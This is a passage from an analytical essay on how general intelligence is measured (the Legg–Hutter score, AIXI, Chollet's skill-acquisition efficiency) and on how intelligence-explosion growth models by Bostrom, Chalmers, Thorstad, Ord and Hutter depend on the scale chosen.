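Unlike Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter leave computational efficiency out of their measure of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They consider intelligence per unit of computation an important goal for engineers, but a separate quantity. Agents that learn from little data do score higher on their measure, because slow learners miss rewards while they learn.

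### AIXI and the choice of weights

The agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score is a theoretical one that Hutter named AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, using the formula's weights as initial probabilities. After each observation it updates the probabilities, then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across all the hypotheses. It explores when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring. No agent has a higher weighted average reward, but Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. A specialised program may beat it on a particular set of tests.

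No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score for a real system. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in the score. Instead of calculating an exact score, Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addressed how to build such a test and acknowledged that it was not straightforward.

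The ranking also depends on the weights, which is a deeper problem. In the example above, suppose that air combat has a complexity of 1 and the two puzzles have complexities of 2 and 3. Although neither agent has changed, the specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist still scores 0.35.

The choice of reference computer can cause this kind of reversal. On a computer with a built-in flight simulator, a very short program could describe air combat. A well-known theorem shows that switching computers changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program. But a shift of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

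In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that the choice of weights can greatly shift the ranking. For any agent whose first action is known, one can construct an environment that gives no reward ever after that action and full reward for ever after any other. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the total weight and every other environment keeps some small share, the agent scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. This works even against an AIXI designed for different weights. Conversely, for any behaviour that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there are weights that bring it as close as one likes to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

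Bad weights can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. Suppose its initial weights imply that departing from a certain routine will almost certainly end all rewards for ever. As long as the routine yields reasonable rewards, AIXI follows it and never gets the evidence that would correct the error. In a game of predicting bits, it could keep following a routine that predicts a third of them correctly, although tossing a coin would get half right. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the general conclusion that, with a bad choice of weights, AIXI may never come to act optimally.

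These examples are deliberately perverse, and Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the reference computer can change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the computer was simple. That may be true, but no one has shown which computer is the natural choice. One attempt to derive a stable set of probabilities over computers from how easily each can simulate the others failed because no such set exists. Requiring a short translation program to and from some standard computer still leaves open which computer should be the standard.

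*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions in a wide range of environments but does not accept Occam's razor, the principle behind the weights, as a reason for this definition. The objection seems serious for forecasting, because the tasks that would give an AI system great influence, such as research or negotiation, need not have short descriptions.

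### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Leike and Hutter also show that an agent could, in principle, get close to the top score with a table of what AIXI would do for a certain number of steps. The agent would learn nothing; it would follow the table and then repeat one action for ever. The repetition would barely affect the total, because distant rewards count for very little in their version of the measure.

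Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, a definition under which that agent would do badly. He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. An assessment therefore has to account for the range of tasks, the knowledge built into the system (its "priors"), its experience, and how far each task departs from what it has already met. For the same final skill, a system gets more credit if the task was less familiar or if it needed fewer priors or less experience.

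If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000, the first is more intelligent on this task. The comparison would be much less clear if the first program's developers had given it a strategy for a very similar game.

Chollet uses this idea to explain why people misjudged chess programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a human grandmaster must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other things. A program's skill may instead come largely from the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

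The air combat programs gained skill over nine months. Showing that they also gained intelligence, in Chollet's sense, would require evidence that the later programs could reach a given standard on new tasks with less training or less built-in knowledge. The same evidence would be needed for any test on which scores improve because developers have added training data.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner formerly at Meta, takes a similar view. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he suggests that current language models are not intelligent, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. This is stricter than Chollet's definition, under which learning from a little experience counts towards intelligence.

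Chollet's measure is hard to apply to large AI models because their experience is so vast and varied that one can rarely be sure a task is new to them. It is also unclear whether to measure the finished model or the process that trained it. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI should be compared with a training method, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one should first give AIXI the same training data.

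Chollet's definition also depends on which tasks are chosen. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses puzzles that require only knowledge close to what he considers innate in people. This makes comparisons with people fairer, but Chollet presents ARC as a test of a human-like form of general intelligence.

### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think that any choice of tasks and weights is arbitrary. They too understand general intelligence as the capacity to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but they deny that it reduces to one number. Someone could list the types of task, assign weights and conclude that a system's intelligence is 3.56, but an equally plausible list could give a very different result. It is not obvious, for example, how much picking out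 objects in a cluttered room should count compared with solving verbal puzzles.

The intelligence explosion claim has a problem if minds can't be put in a linear order of intelligence. A graph of exponential growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't be that quantity without such an order.

They also object to using people as the standard. Human plans fail almost at once in the deep sea or interstellar space, and people cannot detect electric fields in water. AI systems have different strengths and gaps, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel call them "strange" intelligences and expect them to combine superhuman performance with errors that few people would make. Some image classifiers, for instance, mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to see. People fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that they lack general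 intelligence, so these errors do not prove critics' claim that the classifiers understand nothing. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score does not show that an AI system has broad abilities.

Even so, Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Some comparisons therefore do not depend on exactly how tasks are weighted. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it scores higher with any positive weights. The weights matter when each system is better than the other at some tasks, as with the specialist and the generalist.

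A forecast that AI will get better at everything therefore makes sense without an agreed scale, but a forecast of how fast it will improve is more difficult. If the generalist in the earlier example improves from 0.4 to 0.8 in all three environments, its score doubles under any weights. If it improves from 0.4 to 1 in air combat alone, its score rises by 21 per cent when air combat has the lowest weight and by 86 per cent when it has the highest. The arbitrary choice of weights matters less the more evenly abilities improve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated, and how strongly they are correlated in AI systems is an empirical question.

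### One general method or many narrow ones

Even if general intelligence can be measured, it might be a poor goal for AI research. Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, suggests that the term makes a collection of abilities sound like one thing. He notes that researchers had thought in terms of general intelligence since the field began, but that the successes in chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driving came from narrow systems.

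Armstrong illustrates the worry with a model in which an AI has social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Its power is the product of the three, so a serious weakness in any of them greatly reduces it. Suppose the following designs take equal effort to build.

| Design (social, spatial, scientific) | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

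The specialist is the best choice even though the formula penalises imbalance. Armstrong supposes that different kinds of intelligence interfere with each other, so that combining it with a spatial specialist (5, 100, 5) achieves only (21, 21, 5). The combination's power is 2,205, less than that of either specialist alone. Without interference, it might achieve (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

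The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the assumptions about effort and interference. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that if specialists were so much easier to build, evolution should have produced many species with specialised intelligence for the things people now do. Instead it produced one species whose members can specialise in chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other fields. Armstrong replied that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised. He thought human success might show only that a little understanding and planning can achieve a lot.

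Armstrong's appeal to the historical record is much weaker now than it was in 2014. Genewein and colleagues list achievements of recent AI models, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language, and the discovery of nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. But mathematics and programming are related fields, so these results are weaker evidence about abilities that have less in common.

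How much effort it takes to make a system broadly capable depends partly on how general intelligence works. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts two hypotheses. On the compact hypothesis, there are efficient methods that work across most real-world problems and are not assembled from narrower ones, so getting better at prediction in one domain would reliably help in others. On the ensemble hypothesis, general intelligence consists of many narrow optimisers and a way of selecting, generating and combining them. A system would usually have to learn each new domain to become good at it, and improvements in one domain would help much less in others. The essay infers that AI progress would be considerably slower in an ensemble world, because work on any one ability would help in fewer domains.

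Its evidence for the ensemble hypothesis comes mainly from the brain. Damage to a particular region can leave adults unable to tell faces apart, although they still recognise objects, and a very rare condition leaves people able to recognise faces but not objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. A fully general method for recognising faces would not narrow in this way. However, in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision is used for other tasks, such as reading Braille, which suggests a more flexible learning method.

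Yudkowsky argues that different tasks have more in common than they appear to. Someone who claimed that driving blue cars and driving red cars required separate abilities would be ignoring the work that the two tasks share, which is nearly all of it. He thinks people make a milder version of this mistake when they compare, say, sailing a ship with working at a forge, because they can see the differences but not the shared work in the brain. But he accepts that some tasks have specialised solutions. Go turned out to be one of them, contrary to some serious predictions.

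The two hypotheses differ less than they seem to, because the ensemble hypothesis allows a system to generate narrow optimisers as it needs them. A commenter on Armstrong's essay similarly suggested that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be one that acquires skills by producing specialised modules. If AI researchers improved that module, the system would get better at learning many tasks at once, much as it would on the compact hypothesis. Forecasts depend on how much of the work of mastering a task is specific to that task. Experiments can test this directly in AI systems, while brain anatomy gives only indirect evidence about them.

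### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became a public quarrel in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, where machines easily beat people because playing well requires exploring a large tree of possible moves, and people have too little memory to do that properly.

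Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. He calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and large AI models come close to this. As for chess, he found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game.

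Hassabis is right that playing chess worse than machines does not make people narrow. General intelligence requires competence at many things, and few definitions require the best possible performance at each. But his criterion is too weak for forecasting. An ordinary computer with enough memory can also run any computable procedure, and the criterion does not distinguish a learner that needs a day for each new skill from one that needs a million years. The intelligence explosion claim is about speed, so Chollet's question of how much experience a system needs is more relevant.

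*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents his side of the argument at greater length. It calls for AI that specialises and aims for superhuman performance in its specialities. It proposes replacing artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outdo people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps in what people can do. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the paper sorts existing definitions of AGI by whether they emphasise learning or performance and by the range of tasks they cover. It objects that definitions limited to human abilities are not general, and that others are inconsistent or impossible to measure.

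The proposed replacement is very broad. A system that could learn to surpass people at everything important would have general intelligence by most of the definitions above, including the one that Chilson and Schwitzgebel use. LeCun and Hassabis therefore seem to disagree more about what to call a broad learner, and whether it should specialise in a few skills at a time, than about whether one is possible. The word "important" also serves the same purpose as the weights in the Legg–Hutter score, but leaves open who decides what is important.

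### A smooth score with a jagged profile

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, accept that AI systems may have very uneven abilities but still think an overall measure makes sense. They argue that, with ideal algorithms, the Legg–Hutter score varies smoothly with computing power, while an actual system's capability profile may be jagged compared with people's.

An average can rise smoothly even when its components do not. Suppose a score gives equal weight to 1,000 tasks, and a system either fails a task completely or masters it. If the system masters ten more tasks each month, its score rises by 0.01 a month. After 30 months the score is 0.3, and performance is as uneven as it can be at that score, with perfect results on 300 tasks and complete failure on the other 700.

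This answers the claim that jaggedness alone rules out a meaningful overall score, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main objection remains because the average still needs weights. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the Legg–Hutter score literally, and they consider giving more weight to tasks of present or future human interest. That would make the scale depend on human concerns, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call anthropocentric. Such weighting is reasonable for forecasting how AI will affect people, provided that the forecast states the weights.

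The smoothness also depends on ideal algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues allow that real progress may be as uneven as the profiles. Even a perfectly smooth score would leave out the order in which a system masters tasks, which forecasters need to know. In the example of the 1,000 tasks, the graph of the overall score would look the same whether AI research was among the first ten tasks mastered or the last ten.

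## How growth models depend on the measure chosen

Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion usually represent capability as a single number and describe how fast it rises. Few specify what one unit of it represents. This matters because the same sequence of machines can show steady growth on one scale, explosive growth on another and a plateau on a third.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's model is d*I*/d*t* = *D*/*R*, where *I* is intelligence, *D* is design effort and *R* is recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise *I* by one unit. If an AI system does all its own design work and its design effort equals its intelligence, the growth curve depends entirely on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

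| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | Hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |
| Stays constant | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | Exponential |
| Rises as √*I* | d*I*/d*t* = √*I* | Quadratic |
| Rises as *I* | d*I*/d*t* = 1 | Linear |

Bostrom derives an intelligence explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Thorstad explains that Bostrom starts from Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Allowing for better software as well, Bostrom supposes that capability doubles every 18 months and that people achieve this with roughly constant design effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capability as the one before, so if it takes the same effort, the effort per unit halves.

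The explosion begins when the system contributes to its own design. If outside researchers keep supplying one unit of effort and the system adds *I* units, with *I* starting at one, then *I* reaches infinity in 18 months, as in Bostrom's model.

Now suppose someone measures the same machines by the number of doublings since the start. Under constant effort this number rises by one every 18 months, so recalcitrance is constant. If design effort rises in proportion to the number of doublings, that number grows only exponentially and never becomes infinite.

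The two versions differ because "design effort is proportional to intelligence" is a different empirical claim on each scale. A machine that has gone from ten doublings to twenty does 1,024 times as much research as before on the original scale, but only twice as much on the new one. Choosing between them requires evidence about how much research each machine can do, which Moore's law does not provide.

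The equation also requires an estimate of how much of the effort comes from the system itself. Bostrom calls the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement the "crossover". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to his chapter, gives an example of a system far from that point. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time and make the next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast.

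The guide gives a reason to doubt Bostrom's case for a fast transition. Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because a human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet and its owners could buy it much more hardware. But developers would probably have used both methods to reach human level, so neither would remain as an easy gain afterwards.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, lets both design effort and recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence:

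d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*)/(*cI* + *d*)

As *I* becomes large, the constants *b* and *d* stop mattering and the speed of growth approaches *a*/*c*. For example, if design effort is *I* and recalcitrance is 1 + *I*, the speed is 0.5 when *I* is 1, 0.9 when *I* is 9 and 0.99 when *I* is 99. The speed never exceeds 1, so growth is at most linear. A system might behave like this if it made the easy improvements first and then had to search longer for each new one.

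According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise for several ways of raising intelligence, including better diet and, eventually, emulating human brains on computers. This contradicts Benthall's claim that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. For AI software, Bostrom finds recalcitrance hard to judge and thinks it could be very low if only one insight were still missing.

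Benthall also gives a reason to expect high recalcitrance in prediction, a skill that contributes to most others. A system that revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, can improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better initial probabilities or collecting better data. It cannot be more accurate than a perfect calculation or faster than its hardware allows. It has no sensible way to improve its initial probabilities without data, and both data and hardware come from outside the system.

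Benthall acknowledges that this argument is not decisive. It is a good argument about a sealed-off system that can only rewrite its own code, but AI companies keep giving their systems new hardware and data. Present systems may also be far from the limit on accuracy.

### Proportional gains on a changing scale

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether this is true also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. He concedes that if his argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

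Suppose human intelligence is 1 and each machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent. Generation 49 is the first to pass 100, a level that Chalmers suggests might count as superintelligence. A second measure could be 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the first. It also puts people at 1 and ranks the machines in the same order, but generation 49 scores only about 3 on it, and no machine reaches 100 until generation 2,392.

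Chalmers responds by considering only measures that fit our intuitions well enough for a high score to mean intelligence far beyond the human level. This excludes some perverse scales. But the thesis is about proportions, and our intuitions about which of two systems is more intelligent are much firmer than our intuitions about whether one is twice or ten times as intelligent as the other.

His alternative argument, about any capacity *G* that helps to create systems with more *G*, still needs a scale for *G*, because it too requires proportionate increases. One could measure programming ability by the number of human programmers needed to do the same work in the same time. This scale directly measures design effort, at least for the programming part of AI research. But a system equal to a thousand programmers might be unable to solve any problem too hard for the best of them.

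Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps 100. Thorstad doubts it would hold even that long, because a small loss at each step compounds.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's most general reason for expecting growth to slow is that good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

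Harder ideas do not necessarily prevent accelerating growth, however. Ord shows this with a model by the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work among researchers. The exponent *β*, which is above 0, represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential.

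Suppose instead that AI systems do the research and *A* measures their computational efficiency. If the stock of computers is constant, doubling *A* doubles the research labour they can provide, so *L* is proportional to *A* and the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, the exponent is 0.6 with a fixed number of human researchers. With AI researchers it is 1.2, which gives hyperbolic growth. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but with AI researchers, research labour grows fast enough to make up for it.

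Thorstad also argues against Bostrom's reading of Moore's law on the grounds that ideas get harder to find. The research effort needed to double the capacity of chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so design effort was not constant. He concludes that hardware recalcitrance was rising. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, and a later doubling adds far more units. Doubling the 3,500 transistors on the best chips of 1972 added 3,500, while doubling the 114 billion on the best chips of 2022 would add 114 billion. Even with eighteen times the effort per doubling, the effort per transistor fell enormously.

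If intelligence were simply the number of transistors, and design effort rose in proportion to it, Bostrom's equation would still give hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's conclusion must therefore depend on his other claim, that intelligence rises much more slowly than the number of transistors.

His remaining objections do not depend on how one measures intelligence. A single slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time were eliminated, the program would still run only ten times faster. Improving hardware involves mining, building factories and generating power, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits also constrain hardware. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more closely makes overheating harder to avoid.

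These are good reasons to think growth will end, but a lot of growth could happen first. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He infers that it should be physically possible to run thought a million times faster, so a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. Thorstad's point about slow steps would still apply to any research that has to wait for a factory or an experiment.

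### Elo ratings and diminishing returns

Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues to support the claim that intelligence lags behind computing power. In all five areas the survey covers (chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs), computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that if intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. He says anyone who believes they did needs to explain what "intelligent" means.

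The measure of performance for chess and Go was the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. A player with three times another's strength has three-to-one odds of beating them. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds by ten, so 100 points multiply them by 10^(1/4), or about 1.78.

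The table follows a program that gains 100 points a year and plays against its original version. It ignores draws.

| Years | Elo points gained | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Chess programs' progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of winning, while the share of games won levels off. An author could describe the programs as improving steadily, explosively or hardly at all, depending on the measure.

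This weakens Thorstad's argument about the two games. A straight line in Elo is compatible with strength rising more slowly than computing power, at the same rate, or faster, depending on how many points each doubling of computing power adds. If each doubling adds about 120 points, the odds of beating a fixed opponent also double. If it adds 60, the odds rise only with the square root of computing power, and if it adds 240, they quadruple. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows exponential improvement, and these odds are at least a candidate.

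*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives an example of how much a modest-looking difference can matter. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358 in 2016, against a peak of about 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, possibly the strongest human player in history. The 476-point gap implies that Komodo would score about 94 per cent against him in single games and win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

Much of Thorstad's argument still holds, though. The results for protein folding, weather and oil do not come from Elo ratings, so Ord's point does not apply to them directly. Better odds at chess also do not imply a greater ability to design AI systems. A chess program favoured 1,000 to 1 over its predecessor still cannot design anything, and Thorstad asked for a measure on which gains bring proportionate gains in design ability.

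If strength rises in proportion to computing power raised to a fixed exponent, exponential growth in computing power produces only exponential growth in strength. Hyperbolic growth in strength would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially, or software improvements to supply the extra growth.

Software can contribute a great deal. Yudkowsky notes that the chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. Its rating was about 500 points higher, which corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in its favour, and it used a fifth of the computing power.

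Optimisation power has the same ambiguity as Elo, because bits are also logarithmic. Gaining one bit a year is linear growth in bits but exponential growth in improbability. Yudkowsky himself advises against relying on the measure here, because he thinks that how narrow a target a search can hit does not correspond closely to most of the historical record.

He also warns against choosing one historical curve as the model for AI. Deeper search in chess needs exponentially more computing power, but human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each major step. He suggests working out what causes each curve, for example by modelling chess programs as a product of both hardware and programmers' time.

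### What it takes to reach infinity

Ord asks which growth equations lead to singular growth, meaning growth that would reach infinity in a finite time. Under his starting equation, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, all growth faster than exponential is singular. He shows that this result depends on the choice of equation.

In general, the speed of growth is some function *f*(*A*) of the present level. Gaining a small amount d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

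*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

If the sum is finite, growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and he also requires *f*(*A*) to stay above zero so that growth never stalls.

The function *A* log *A* grows faster than *A* but does not meet the condition. The table compares how long each doubling takes when every curve starts at 2 and takes one year to double for the first time.

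| Doubling | Speed proportional to *A* | Proportional to *A* log *A* | Proportional to *A*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 3rd | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 4th | 1 | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| 10th | 1 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| All of them | infinite | infinite | 2 years |

With *A* log *A*, each doubling takes less time than the last, but infinitely many doublings still cannot fit into a finite time. Even so, after ten years the *A* log *A* curve has doubled 1,023 times, compared with ten times for the exponential curve.

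Ord suggests how such growth could arise. Let *A* be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each one's contribution is proportional to log *A*, because having more colleagues gives each researcher more people to learn from. Total progress is then proportional to *A* log *A*. He accepts that the range of equations between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that a little duplicated work or a growing scarcity of ideas could easily push growth out of it. The range becomes much wider when the model includes the time each improvement takes.

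### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a system benefited from each tiny gain immediately. Real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time the sound takes to travel back. In AI research, each step could take the months needed to train a new model. Ord calls the length of one feedback cycle the generation time.

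Suppose a system's capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its current value. Capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each generation takes a year, it becomes enormous but stays finite. The continuous version of the same rule, also starting at 1, reaches infinity after one year. With a fixed generation time, no rule for improvement can produce a singularity, because only finitely many steps fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

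Ord's main theorem states what is needed instead. Growth in steps is singular if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- Capability rises above every finite level as the number of generations increases.

Even very fast improvement cannot produce a singularity if generation times shrink too slowly. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies capability by 2^*A*. The total time is finite if the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, and adding just 1/*n* to capability each time is then enough to produce a singularity.

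The second example also shows that growth described as "singular" can be slow over any practical period. Starting from zero, capability would need more than 12,000 generations to reach 10.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools may take seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

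He therefore considers another path more plausible. Growth starts at an exponential rate set by human researchers, and the rate rises as AI takes over the work and generation times fall. Once generation times can fall no further, growth settles at a faster exponential rate, and it eventually levels off as capability nears a ceiling. Training data or the limits of neural networks might set that ceiling, which could be well below the highest intelligence physically possible.

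Shrinking doubling times are therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity. If a measure grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and this pattern continued indefinitely, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²). That is faster than exponential but finite at every date, although many people would see a hyperbola in the first three months. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because growth could later speed up or slow down enough to change the outcome.

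### Measures that can become infinite

The choice of measure often determines whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but it has less effect on whether growth is singular. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one rises without limit, the other does too. Chess strength and Elo are similar because Elo is logarithmic in chess strength, and the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. If one of them reached infinity on a certain date, so would the other. Choosing between a quantity and its logarithm therefore does not affect whether there is a singularity.

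The share of games won differs from both, since it can never exceed 100 per cent. Because measures can differ in this way, one can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. If a system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100 per cent.

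An AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, behaves similarly. Suppose a system has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work that a task would take a human, and its horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

| Chance of failure per hour of work | Success on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 6.6 hours |
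| 5% | 95% | 13.5 hours |
| 1% | 99% | 69 hours |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

Between the first row and the fourth, the horizon grows about a hundredfold while success on one-hour tasks rises by less than ten percentage points. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning from a few examples or producing original ideas, and another system might solve harder problems with less computing power. Ord also doubts that longer horizons alone would make generation times fall rapidly, because the horizon measures how long a task a system can manage, not how fast it works.

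A time-horizon curve that rises towards infinity is not evidence of unlimited intelligence. Progress in time horizons still matters, because perfect reliability over long tasks would be extremely useful.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) shows how easily a change of scale can create a singularity. He imagines a world that consists only of chess, in which perfect play has an intelligence of 1. A program's intelligence *I* equals *t* at time *t*, so it approaches 1 steadily, without any explosion. Measuring intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*) instead would keep all programs in the same order, but the value would be 10 when *I* is 0.9, 100 when *I* is 0.99 and infinite when *I* is 1.

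Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a program at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5. But if *I* is the share of games won against a fixed opponent, 1/(1 − *I*) is the odds of winning plus 1. Odds are a sensible way to compare players, so stretching the top of a bounded scale is not enough reason to reject a measure. The test is whether the differences it enlarges have any effect.

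Intelligence can't become infinite on the Legg–Hutter scale, because AIXI's score is the maximum. But Hutter allows that, among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as split seconds decide races. He also admits that nobody knows where people are on the scale. If they are far from the maximum, machines could surpass them by an enormous margin. If they are near it, machines might be faster without being incomprehensibly more intelligent.

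### Explosions in efficiency and in intelligence

Many recent models avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by tracking efficiency instead. They assume an AI system that already does research as well as a person and estimate how quickly the cost of running it will fall. As Ord says, these models describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of available labour, but not an explosion in intelligence. He regards the explosion they describe as something like a lower limit on what could happen, because AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

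Chalmers similarly distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and notes that either could occur without the other. The two could also combine. In Solomonoff's toy model, computer speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. If each doubling also brought a 10 per cent gain in intelligence, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level in that time.

Speed on its own may have little effect. Hutter imagines a simulated society whose inhabitants and surroundings run faster by the same amount. The inhabitants would notice no difference unless they looked outside the simulation. If only the inhabitants ran faster, they could think for longer about each decision, but they would have no more information to think about. Beyond some point, the extra thought might bring little improvement.

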